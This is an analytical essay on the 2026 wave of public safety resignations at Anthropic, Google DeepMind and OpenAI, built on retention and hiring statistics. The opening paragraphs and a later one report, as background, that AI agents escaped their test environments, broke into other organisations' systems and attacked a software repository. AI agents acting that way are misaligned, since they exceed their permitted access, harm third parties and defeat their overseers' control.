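During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that AI agents had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. Benton, Engels and Chughtai all cited such incidents in their statements, and Coxon mentioned them to Axios. Safety researchers had warned for years that AI systems might one day escape from the people running them, and they could now point to cases.

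Evidence was also growing that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The Indian Express reports that in August a research fellow at Anthropic published early evidence that models were getting closer to being able to train other models. That month Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that its models would get out of control from "very low" to "low". On Sunday 6 September, two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky and that he favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. But according to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters on the day Coxon resigned that in late August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

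Many employees had already asked for a slower pace in the July staff letter, which O'Callahan signed. According to Financial Express, so did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who later proposed slowing frontier development in an essay of 12 September. Anyone who called for a slowdown after that date was agreeing with the chief executive of a leading lab, which made speaking less risky than it had been for Coxon four days earlier.

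### Imitation or a common cause

Coxon, Benton, Engels and Chughtai all spoke within seven days, and their statements were not independent of one another. Before September, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had produced fewer than one clear public safety resignation a year. Even at a rate of one a year, if resignations were independent, the chance of four in any given week would be less than one in 100 million under a Poisson distribution.

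Either imitation of Coxon or a common cause, such as the summer's incidents, would produce such a cluster, so the cluster alone does not favour either explanation. The order of the dates is more helpful if we distinguish the decision to leave from the decision to speak publicly.

Most of those who left cannot have been imitating Coxon. Engels and Benton had gone by the end of August, Zarkesh left at about the same time, and Chughtai probably did too. Benton posted about his exit on X on 2 September, six days before Coxon's post. Of those in the group from these two labs, only O'Callahan clearly left after Coxon. He wrote that his exit had "nothing to do with the recent spate of viral resignations" and that he had chosen the date long before, to be free for a backpacking trip. His blog entries from 2023 and 2025 make this easy to believe, though people are not always good judges of what influenced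 them.

The August departures suggest a common cause, but none of the statements makes clear what it was. The summer's incidents fit the timing, but so does the much more ordinary fact that METR was hiring, and two of the four went there. Engels also had offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, so he had presumably been looking for a new job for some time, perhaps since before the incidents became public. He and Chughtai did the same kind of research at the same lab and could have influenced each other privately.

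Coxon's example clearly had an effect on others' decisions to speak publicly. Benton had intended to write about his decision at some point, but Coxon's resignation "made me want to say more now". Engels and Chughtai also published within a week of it, though they could have done so weeks earlier. They did not say that Coxon was the reason, and other news in the same days might have prompted them anyway. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, notes that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of unauthorised access on 9 September, and that two days later researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked the RubyGems software repository in May.

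Zarkesh fits neither account well. He waited eleven weeks after Coxon's post, and he says his reservations hardened over three months of conversations with people outside Anthropic. He mentions "recent events" as a reason for speaking up but does not say which ones. It seems more likely that he made up his mind slowly than that he was influenced by the other resignations.

Press coverage also made the wave look larger. After Coxon, a resignation letter from O'Callahan, a chip-tools engineer in Auckland, became international news. If he had left in November 2025, when he was already thinking about it almost daily, the letter might have reached only the readers of his blog.

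Of the four factors behind each count, the one that changed most in September was the share of leavers who said publicly that safety was a reason. On 31 August there were no clear cases at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, although at least two people, and probably four, had left or were leaving because of AI risk and had not yet said so. Nobody knows how many earlier leavers had the same reason but never found an occasion to say so.

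### How far the gap with OpenAI closed

All seven people meet the rule used for the earlier count, including Zarkesh, who gave AI risk as only part of his reason. Coxon counts towards the total for Anthropic, the employer he resigned from. He also criticised OpenAI but did not say this was why he had left it. The third row below also includes Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, who left Google DeepMind in October over its military contracts. The figures in brackets are for the end of August, and the first three rows are cumulative.

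| Who counts, up to 1 December 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who said AI risk was a reason for leaving | 4 (3) | 3 (0) | 3 (0) |
| Also those who warned about AI when announcing their exit | 5 (4) | 4 (1) | 3 (0) |
| Also those who left over a harmful use of AI | 6 (5) | 4 (1) | 6 (1) |
| Only those in the first row who mainly blamed their own lab | 4 (3) | 2 (0) | 0 (0) |

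Three people could still change these counts. Financial Express lists Caitlin Kalinowski of OpenAI among people who left over similar concerns, but doesn't say what she objected to. She was not in the earlier count, so OpenAI's total would rise by one if she meets the rule. Anthropic's total would rise by one if Jeff Wu left because of the faults he later criticised. Google DeepMind would have a case in the last row if O'Callahan's objection to the goal of their own team counts as blaming the lab.

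OpenAI now has four clear cases and Anthropic has three, so the counts no longer show that the companies' rates differ. If the two companies were the same size and had the same underlying rate, OpenAI would have at least four of the seven cases half the time. Anthropic has accumulated fewer staff-years, so its rate per employee may now be higher than OpenAI's. If it has accumulated half as many, its rate is one and a half times OpenAI's.

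Google DeepMind's position changed even more under the wide definition, which includes people who objected to military use. Up to August, OpenAI would have needed about 20,000 employees on average to match Google DeepMind's rate. Now that each lab has six cases, an average of about 4,000 would be enough.

OpenAI still stands out in the last row, with four people who left and blamed the company's own handling of AI risk, compared with two at Anthropic and none at Google DeepMind. Part of the reason may be that the 2024 and 2026 departures had different triggers. Those in 2024 followed the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal, which was specific to OpenAI, and the people who left had particular leaders to criticize. By the time of the 2026 departures, agents from more than one company had broken into real systems, and every lab was trying to automate its own research.

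## What the retention figures measure

Low turnover is the simplest explanation for the earlier scarcity of public safety resignations at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because if few people leave a lab, few can be leaving in protest. Figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) seem to support this. Of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier, 80 per cent were still there at the end of their second year. The share was 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta.

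These figures are easier to compare with others when converted to yearly attrition rates. If a share *a* of the staff leaves each year, (1 − *a*)² remains after two years, so *a* is 1 minus the square root of the retention figure. For Anthropic that gives 1 − √0.80 = 0.106, or about 11 per cent.

| Employer | Still there after two years | Left within two years | Implied yearly attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
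| Anthropic | 80% | 20% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 22% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 36% | 20% |

The conversion assumes that people are as likely to leave in their first year as in their second. If only 5 per cent of Anthropic's recruits left in the first year, 16 per cent of the rest must have left in the second.

### Whom SignalFire counted

According to *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025), these percentages cover people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. SignalFire followed each of them for two years, so the figures include departures only up to early 2025 and none from 2026.

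Some press accounts described this figure imprecisely. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, called the 80 per cent the retention rate for employees "hired over the last two years". Most of those employees would have had less than two years in which to leave. If Anthropic had hired them at an even pace and already lost a fifth, its yearly attrition would be about 21 per cent, nearly double the rate that the correct definition implies.

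Anthropic's group was also very small. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that the company had 85 employees at the start of the year, apparently 2023, so SignalFire can hardly have followed many more than 100 people there. In a group of 100, the gap between Anthropic and DeepMind amounts to two people. Anthropic's seven founders could account for that gap, since Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) notes that all of them were still at the company in 2026. SignalFire does not say whether it counted founders as hires, but if it did, leaving them out would lower Anthropic's figure to about 78 per cent, the same as DeepMind's.

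The gap with OpenAI is harder to dismiss. If 100 people each decide independently whether to stay and 80 do, the underlying retention rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 87 per cent. OpenAI's 67 per cent is outside that range, so the difference is probably real. However, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) describes both start-ups' retention as difficult to assess because of their small headcounts and short histories.

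SignalFire took its data from public LinkedIn profiles, which people do not always keep up to date. Jackson gives the example of two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta but had not changed their profiles. Such delays make the old employer's retention look better than it is. The effect could be larger at DeepMind, which reportedly pays some researchers for up to a year while a non-compete keeps them from joining a rival.

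SignalFire's figure for Meta covers the whole company, including everyone who works on Facebook and Instagram, because Meta's AI division has no LinkedIn page of its own. The 78 per cent figure for DeepMind presumably describes the smaller company that existed before the April 2023 merger with Google's Brain team, since most of the recruits it counts joined before then.

SignalFire, which published the report, also had an interest in a striking result. It invests in young AI companies and helps them recruit using Beacon, the data platform behind the report, so the report advertises Beacon too. SignalFire announced Anthropic's "80% retention dominance" based on a two-point lead. There is no sign that it favored Anthropic in particular, and Anthropic is not among the notable investments it lists. SignalFire attributed the retention to Anthropic's culture, autonomy for staff, flexible work and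 the popularity of Claude models with developers, and did not mention safety. This explanation is only an interpretation, since LinkedIn profiles do not record motives.

The two-year cut-off is another drawback for anyone studying protest. Alex Turner had been at Google DeepMind for more than two years when he resigned over the Pentagon contract, so a measure like SignalFire's would count him as retained. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic after four months, would count as a loss, but so would a colleague who left the same week for a higher salary. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired, would also count as a loss if he had been there for less than two years.

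### Moves between the labs

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. These ratios describe where engineers moved and don't necessarily show which lab they trusted most.

Despite the word "likely", the ratios seem to compare numbers of people rather than each engineer's chance of moving. SignalFire attributed part of the DeepMind figure to the lab's "larger, tenured team", but size would not matter if the ratios were already adjusted for it. Suppose one lab has 1,000 engineers, another has 100, and 2 per cent of each group moves to the other lab. Twenty people move one way and two the other, a ratio of 10 to 1, although engineers at both labs are equally likely to switch.

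According to Pasricha's headcounts, OpenAI had about 4.4 times as many employees as Anthropic early in 2023 and 2.6 times as many later that year. Dividing the 8-to-1 ratio by these numbers gives a rough correction for size, and suggests that an OpenAI employee was about two or three times as likely to move to Anthropic as an Anthropic employee was to move to OpenAI. That is still a clear preference, though a much weaker one.

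Adjusting for company size could remove the apparent preference for Anthropic over DeepMind altogether. DeepMind had roughly 4,000 employees in 2024, while Anthropic grew from 300 in late 2023 to about 940 at the end of 2024. Based on Anthropic's 2024 headcount, a DeepMind employee was about 2.6 times as likely to move to Anthropic as an Anthropic employee was to move to DeepMind. Based on its 2023 headcount, DeepMind was 13 times Anthropic's size and its employees were slightly less likely to switch. SignalFire's analysis covers both years, so the answer probably lies between the two.

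Vacancies also distort the comparison. Anthropic had to hire at least 640 people to grow from 300 to 940, and a company hiring that quickly will attract staff from every competitor, whatever those staff think of its safety record.

### How growth flatters a lab

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes more recent figures from Zeki Data, a British data company. In August 2026 Zeki compiled public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, and it may have missed some people in the roles it covered. Leaving out managers matters because several of those who resigned publicly, including Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma, had led teams.

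Zeki compared arrivals with departures. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. At Google DeepMind the ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. That last quarter was only about half over when Zeki compiled its data.

A high ratio of hires to departures can mean that few people leave or that the company hires many. For example, two labs might each start the year with 100 researchers and lose ten. Their researchers were equally inclined to leave, but if one lab only replaces its leavers while the other doubles in size by hiring 110 people, their ratios are 1 to 1 and 11 to 1.

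To separate departures from growth, let *S* be the staff at the start of the year, *D* the number who leave, *R* the arrivals-to-departures ratio and *g* the yearly growth. The lab hires *RD* people and loses *D*, so its staff grows by (*R* − 1)*D*. That increase is also *gS*, which gives

*D* / *S* = *g* / (*R* − 1)

Zeki put yearly growth in research and engineering staff at 152 per cent for Anthropic, 97 per cent for OpenAI and 27 per cent for Google DeepMind. As a share of staff at the start of the year, departures were therefore 1.52 / 21, or about 7 per cent, at Anthropic and 0.97 / 4.7, or about 21 per cent, at OpenAI. Anthropic's ratio is almost four times OpenAI's, but the share of staff who left OpenAI is less than three times the share who left Anthropic.

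These results are unreliable because the ratios are for 2025 alone, whereas the growth rates appear to be averages since 2022. If OpenAI's technical staff grew by only 50 per cent in 2025, the formula gives departures of 11 per cent instead of 21.

Anthropic's result is more reliable because its growth in 2025 is known independently. According to Observer, it had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and roughly 2,300 a year later. That growth of 145 per cent again gives departures of about 7 per cent. Technical staff probably grew a little more slowly than the whole company. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports, from a study of internal records by the Anthropic Institute, that technical staff fell from 61 to 56 per cent of the workforce in a year. If their share fell similarly in 2025, departures would be about 6 per cent.

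Even 6 or 7 per cent overstates how readily people left Anthropic, because some of the leavers had joined during the year. Dividing by the average number of staff over the year, rather than the number at the start, gives about 4 per cent for Anthropic and 14 per cent for OpenAI, assuming both grew steadily at Zeki's rates.

SignalFire's ratios for engineers are far lower than Zeki's. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* cites SignalFire research from August 2025, which found that Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google as a whole. Some of the difference may come from the choice of period and job titles, but the ratio itself may also be unreliable. If Anthropic's engineering staff only doubled in the year, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that departures equalled 60 per cent of the opening staff, which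 is very hard to reconcile with SignalFire's finding that 80 per cent of an earlier group stayed for two years. The ratio may count some changes of job title as departures.

Both firms nevertheless put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third. The order is more trustworthy than any of the ratios.

### The stock market filing

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to describe its workforce, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, dated 26 October 2026, was a natural place to look for an official attrition rate. The workforce numbers that reporters and analysts took from it are headcounts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* cites growth from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, and thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives the same final number.

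Headcount counts only the people who remain after others leave. Anthropic had about 4,200 staff-years of employment over those 21 months, using the 2,300 employees at the end of 2025 as a midpoint. About 460 people would have left at a yearly attrition rate of 11 per cent, and about 760 at OpenAI's rate of 18 per cent. Either way, Anthropic would have ended with 5,300 employees if it hired enough replacements.

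The headcounts show how dated SignalFire's result had become by September 2026. Even if all of the 100 or so recruits it followed had stayed, they would have made up about 2 per cent of Anthropic's workforce, and at least 82 per cent of employees had joined since the end of 2024. It is too early to know how many of these newer employees will stay for two years, but in January 2026 SignalFire was still promoting the 80 per cent figure as a lesson for start-ups.

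The other evidence from the time of the listing is impressionistic. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that the filing describes competition for qualified employees as exceptionally intense. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a platform that tracks shares in private companies, told CNN in November that Anthropic had had a very low departure rate. Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, which relays the interview, gives no figure for that rate.

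### How much retention can explain

According to SignalFire, 33 per cent of OpenAI's recruits and 20 per cent of Anthropic's left within two years. OpenAI would therefore lose 1.65 times as many people as Anthropic from a group of equal size. These figures are a better basis for judging the early resignations than Zeki's data for 2025, because they cover the first half of 2024, when William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Leike left OpenAI.

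A factor of 1.65 is too small to account for the gap in public resignations. If the two companies had been the same size and their leavers equally worried and outspoken, OpenAI's three clear cases before September 2026 would imply an expected 1.8 at Anthropic. Anthropic's better retention would then have prevented about one public resignation and raised the chance of seeing none there from 5 to 16 per cent.

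Anthropic's smaller size could explain as much of its early record as its better retention does, or more. If Anthropic had half of OpenAI's staff-years, with its better retention, the expected number of clear cases would be 0.9, and there would be none about 40 per cent of the time. Size, retention and luck together could therefore explain the early record, though retention is a modest part of the explanation.

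The change in September 2026 also counts against retention as the main cause. Anthropic went from no clear case to three within three months. If low turnover had been keeping the number of cases low, we would expect departures to have surged at about the same time. There is no report of a surge, and Benson still described departures as very low in November.

### Safety teams may differ from the rest

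The difference among safety researchers could be much larger than company-wide rates show. The only available figure for a safety group is Kokotajlo's estimate that about 14 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff left within months in 2024. At the company's general attrition rate of 18 per cent, a group of that size would lose five or six people in a year. Safety staff were evidently leaving much faster than their colleagues, but this doesn't show in SignalFire's 67 per cent figure because they were such a small part of the company.

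There is no equivalent number for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. SignalFire reported on whole companies, and Zeki broke down its published results by fields such as language models, computer vision and robotics. If Anthropic's safety researchers left at the company's overall rate of 11 per cent a year, OpenAI's were leaving at least four times as fast during the worst months of 2024. A difference of that size could explain most of the gap in public resignations. But Anthropic's safety staff may have left faster than its other employees without speaking publicly.

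This is the main reason not to rule out retention at Anthropic. Settling the question would require knowing how many safety researchers each lab employed at the start of 2024 and how many of them were still there a year later. An outsider could roughly estimate both numbers from the author lists of safety papers, though these omit people who publish little and include some who never worked at the lab.

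### Google DeepMind lost people without losing them in public

The evidence against retention as the explanation is stronger at Google DeepMind, which lost many people and still had few public safety resignations. With about 4,000 employees and yearly attrition of 12 per cent, it would have lost roughly 1,600 people between the merger of April 2023 and August 2026. Turner was the only one known to have publicly given any risk from AI as his reason. If the lab had lost people at OpenAI's rate, and they had been as willing to speak as its actual leavers, we would expect 1.5 such cases instead of one.

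Several of the people who left were among the best-known researchers in the field. Nolan reports that in June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on the Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, where a quarter of the technical staff who left DeepMind over the past year also went. In August the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years at Google to start a company called Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. David Silver, who led much of the lab's work on game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, had left earlier in the year to found his own company.

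It is less certain that the overall rate of departures had risen. The fall in Zeki's ratio from 12 to 2 could reflect slower hiring as well as more exits, and DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. With a ratio of 2 and growth of 27 per cent, the formula gives departures of 27 per cent of opening staff. That is probably too high, because the lab probably grew more slowly in 2026 than its average since 2022. If it was growing by 10 per cent, departures were also 10 per cent, no worse than before.

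The AlphaFold2 paper has 29 named authors, and 13 of them have left, according to Zeki. That is less dramatic than it sounds, because the paper came out in 2021 and the average loss is about 11 per cent a year, almost exactly what SignalFire's 78 per cent implies for DeepMind's recruits in general. The exits of 2026 stand out for the seniority of the people who left and for how many of them left within a few months.

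The argument about resignations requires only that many people left. Three current and two former employees told Nolan they thought people were leaving because of cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of their stock market listings, low morale, and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. Zeki's researchers added that stricter rules on publishing research may have made the lab less attractive. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

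None of these reasons concerns the danger of AI. Five people are too few to represent everyone who left, and someone with a private fear about AI might well give a reporter a more ordinary reason. But the interviews, published less than two weeks before Coxon's resignation, are consistent with most people leaving the lab for commercial or scientific reasons. They are also consistent with O'Callahan's account of his conversations with colleagues there in 2025.

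## Hiring for mission and the arrival of people from OpenAI

Anthropic's staff may have protested less because of who they were when they arrived. This could have happened in two ways. Under *selection at hiring*, a lab takes on people who already accept its strategy, so fewer of them later object. Under *sorting between labs*, people who object to one lab move to another, and observers record their protest at the lab they left. They work quietly at the lab they joined, but they have already quit one lab and might quit again.

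Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and publicly objected to how it treated safety, but he went straight to Anthropic, which also builds frontier models. He evidently still thought that safety researchers should work at such companies.

### Who joins Anthropic

Anthropic's founders were friends and colleagues before they started the company. In a conversation among the founders that Anthropic recorded, one recalls meeting several of the others at 19, sitting beside Dario Amodei at Google Brain and then working with all of them at OpenAI. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that more than half of the founding team lived at some point in the same group house in San Francisco. The charity 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do the most good with their careers, has recommended that engineers join Anthropic. Shaya Zarkesh, who left in 2026, wrote that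 the company selects for altruistic employees and leaders, and that this was much of why he joined.

Someone who will give up money for the public good is, if anything, more likely to resign over a danger to the public, so hiring altruists would not in itself reduce protest. But altruists might protest less if they also held a belief that Jacob Coxon found among his colleagues, that the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead of its rivals. Zarkesh explains that if Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead is itself altruistic, and a compromise on safety principles becomes easier to justify. He adds that people who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. Coxon made a similar point to Axios, describing what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China". Both men had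 rejected the company's reasoning by then, and they may exaggerate how widely their colleagues shared it.

Hiring for agreement does not always work. Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic in 2022 after talking to a co-founder about making AI go well. Within weeks he doubted that the work matched the mission, because the company was putting effort into commercial products such as automated customer support. He also questioned whether its approach to alignment would work for more capable systems. NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* quotes his thoughts at the time: "I can't win any of the arguments." He decided he needed better arguments, resigned in April 2023, and later described the experience in a public essay.

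Vendrov held a junior role, reconstructed much of the story from memory and warns readers not to treat it as a description of the whole company. If his doubts about alignment count as a safety reason, his essay is a delayed statement and Anthropic's total rises by one. His case also suggests that selection continues after hiring, because newcomers who cannot accept the strategy leave early and the people who remain are more alike than the people who were hired.

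Anthropic's strategy has changed, which should weaken the effect. According to Zarkesh, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Employees who joined because they agreed with the early caution may not support the current strategy.

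It is also hard to keep hiring for conviction while growing more than fivefold in 21 months. If mission fit were the main reason staff stayed, departures should have risen as less committed recruits arrived, but there is little sign that they had by September 2026. The stock market filing puts "regrettable attrition" at 1 per cent over the 12 months to September, according to Freedom Bunker, and Anthropic credits its culture for this. Companies generally use this term for losing people they wanted to keep, and they decide who counts, so we cannot compare the figure with the 11 per cent a year implied by SignalFire's data.

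One per cent of an average workforce of a little over 3,000 would be about 30 people. Coxon, Joe Benton and Zarkesh all left during those 12 months, and all three have publicly given AI risk as a reason. If Anthropic regretted losing all of them, they would make up about a tenth of the departures it regretted.

### The people who came from OpenAI

The first people to come from OpenAI were Anthropic's seven founders. Dario Amodei wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Fortune (2025) reports that he, his sister Daniela and several other researchers left partly because they worried that OpenAI was putting commercial success before safety.

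The clearest later case is Leike, who joined Anthropic in the same month he resigned from OpenAI, "to continue the superalignment mission", as he put it. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) wrote that Leike's new job sounded almost identical to his old one. She concluded that a lab's safety record might be becoming a recruiting advantage, and that Anthropic had so far gained the most from it.

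John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, made the same move in August 2024 and rejected that interpretation. He wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, quotes his farewell: "I’m not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI." He also praised the leadership's commitment to the field, which was more than a polite farewell required.

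| Moved | Person | Direction | Safety as a reason for leaving the first lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Seven founders | OpenAI to Anthropic | Yes, in part, according to press accounts |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic | Yes, in his own words |
| Aug. 2024 | John Schulman | OpenAI to Anthropic | No, he denied it |
| 2024 | Jeff Wu | OpenAI to Anthropic | Not known |
| 2026 | Jacob Coxon | OpenAI to Anthropic | Not known |
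| Feb. 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic to OpenAI | None reported |

Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* says that Coxon joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, but gives no source. The table covers only people whose moves attracted attention. Many more engineers made the same move, not necessarily because of safety.

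### What a move conceals

Suppose that lab A employs 100 researchers who worry about how it handles AI risk. In one year 40 of them leave, and 30 of those join lab B, which has a better reputation. Lab A now has 40 exits and lab B has none, but lab B has gained 30 people who were willing to quit. Comparing the exits would make lab B's staff look content, even though 30 of them have only just arrived.

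Suppose that lab B satisfies the newcomers better, so that only a tenth of them leave each year, and that 21 per cent of those who leave go public, as Kokotajlo's figures for OpenAI suggest. The chance that none of the newcomers resigns publicly would then be slightly above 50 per cent in the first year and about 30 per cent over two years. If they instead left lab B as fast as they had left lab A, the chance of no public resignation in the first year would be below 10 per cent. Sorting would therefore delay public resignations, and the delay would be longer if lab B really is better.

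Changing labs can also take the place of a public statement. A researcher who thinks lab A is careless and takes a similar job at lab B has already acted on that belief, and doesn't need to antagonise former colleagues by announcing it. If all 30 movers stay quiet, only the other ten leavers might speak, so sorting lowers the number of public resignations at lab A too. Some people may have left OpenAI over safety and gone to Anthropic without saying why. Leike also changed labs, and outsiders can classify his departure only because he explained it publicly.

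### People who moved and left again

At least three people had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and left again by December 2026. Schulman stayed for five months before joining a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and Goldman found no explanation for why he left so soon. Wu later criticised both companies, and Coxon accused both on the day he resigned. These cases fit the idea that people who have quit one lab are ready to quit another, but nobody can say whether former OpenAI employees leave Anthropic more readily than their colleagues without knowing how many it has hired.

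The timing fits the sorting explanation less well. If the people who moved in 2024 had still been discontented, they should have been among the first to protest, but the first was Coxon, who had arrived only four months earlier. He is also the only one of Anthropic's three clear cases known to have come from OpenAI. Public protest did begin after a delay, as we would expect from sorting, but the summer's incidents explain the timing better than the 2024 arrivals do.

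Safety staff have also moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI appointed Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, as head of preparedness, a role responsible for anticipating severe harms from its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Sam Altman called him "by far the best candidate". Scandinaro warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was not much time, but news reports mention no complaint from him about Anthropic.

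Scandinaro was clearly worried about AI, yet he went to the lab with the weaker reputation for safety. He may have thought he could do more good there, or he may have wanted a more senior job. If unexplained moves from OpenAI to Anthropic count as silent protests, his would count as a protest against Anthropic, but nothing he said supports that. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* reports that two others who left Anthropic around the same time, the engineer Harsh Mehta and the AI scientist Behnam Neyshabur, also seemed to be staying in or around the industry.

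In *The Singularity Paradox*, a commentary on Coxon's resignation, Alberto argues that the news follows people who move between labs and overlooks those who leave the industry. He claims there are many like Coxon but gives no number. If he is right, press coverage exaggerates how often worried researchers move to another lab.

Sorting also requires a lab that worried people still consider better. Leike thought he had found one in 2024. Two years later, Benton, Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai saw the problem as industry-wide, and none of them announced a move to another frontier lab. When joining a rival would no longer address the objection, speaking publicly is one of the few ways left to act on it. That may partly explain the burst of statements in September, although Benton and Engels also had jobs waiting at METR.

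### Where Google DeepMind's leavers went

Nolan reported in August 2026 that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, according to Zeki Data.

Many people may have left Google DeepMind for Anthropic because of safety without needing to explain why in public. Suppose that Google DeepMind has 4,000 employees and loses 12 per cent of them a year, as SignalFire's data imply. That would be 480 people, and if Zeki's 25 per cent held for all staff, 120 of them would join Anthropic. If only one in 20 of those 120 moved because of safety, there would be six unannounced safety exits a year. In the more than three years before September 2026, Google DeepMind had one public case, that of Alex Turner, who objected to military use.

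But the destinations alone are weak evidence of motive. Meta, which made cash-heavy offers, took almost as many people as Anthropic, which was preparing to list its shares. Anthropic may also have attracted people who wanted to stay with colleagues. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold with John Jumper, joined Anthropic shortly after he did. In an earlier article about people leaving for Anthropic, Nolan named two former Google researchers, Niki Parmar and Neil Houlsby, but gave no reason for either move. A better test would compare Anthropic's 25 per cent with its share of all hiring in the field that year, and check whether safety researchers chose Anthropic more often than other DeepMind leavers did.

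Selection at hiring worked differently at DeepMind, whose longer-serving employees joined a research lab. Their reported grievance is that it became a product division, and limits on publishing are part of that. Nolan cites a *Financial Times* report from April 2025 that the lab had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research. People who came for open-ended science have good reason to leave under such rules, but their disappointment gives them nothing to warn the public about. This would explain many quiet exits without assuming that people kept quiet out of loyalty or fear.

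Safety researchers could also object to the same rules because, according to the *Financial Times*, the rules made it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in the company's products. Finding weaknesses in AI models is a large part of safety research. Engels, Chughtai and Turner, however, became known for a different complaint.

Statements about leaving are poor evidence of why these researchers, or the colleagues who stayed, had chosen Google DeepMind. Two careers suggest that some did not see it as second best to Anthropic. Neel Nanda worked at Anthropic before he joined Google DeepMind, and Engels refused Anthropic's offer when he left. A researcher who expects Google to build very capable AI whatever happens may join to make it safer from inside, even if they don't think Google is the most careful company. Someone with that motive would be less surprised by commercial pressure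 than a scientist who joined for the freedom to do research. They might also be less likely to leave for Anthropic, where many people already work on the same problems.

### Whether Anthropic simply behaved better

Anthropic's staff may also have stayed because the company took safety more seriously than its rivals did. Some of the best support for this comes from critics who left, since they have little reason to invent praise. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, and Zarkesh praises it for letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next large pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. But Zarkesh describes these sacrifices as recent, so they cannot explain why so few people protested in 2023 or 2024.

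Good conduct and selection both predict few resignations as long as nothing changes. If a lab's conduct gets worse, people who stayed because of its conduct should start to leave, while people who believe that Anthropic must keep up with its rivals should accept the change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause capabilities progress under certain conditions, which Zarkesh counts among its concessions to competition. More than six months passed before anyone clearly resigned in public over AI risk. This favours selection only slightly, because employees may have thought the new policy was no worse than the old one, or disliked it and waited for their shares to vest.

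Employees who didn't choose the mission, such as those who joined because Anthropic bought their company, would provide a cleaner comparison. If selection explains why public safety resignations are rare, these employees should leave sooner than colleagues who applied because of the mission. If they stay equally long, both good conduct by the company and good pay become more likely explanations.

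Comparing how quickly people who have worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic leave each company would make Anthropic look better even if the two companies behaved identically. The comparison would hold temperament constant, but it would include only people who have already left OpenAI and omit their former colleagues who were content there and stayed.

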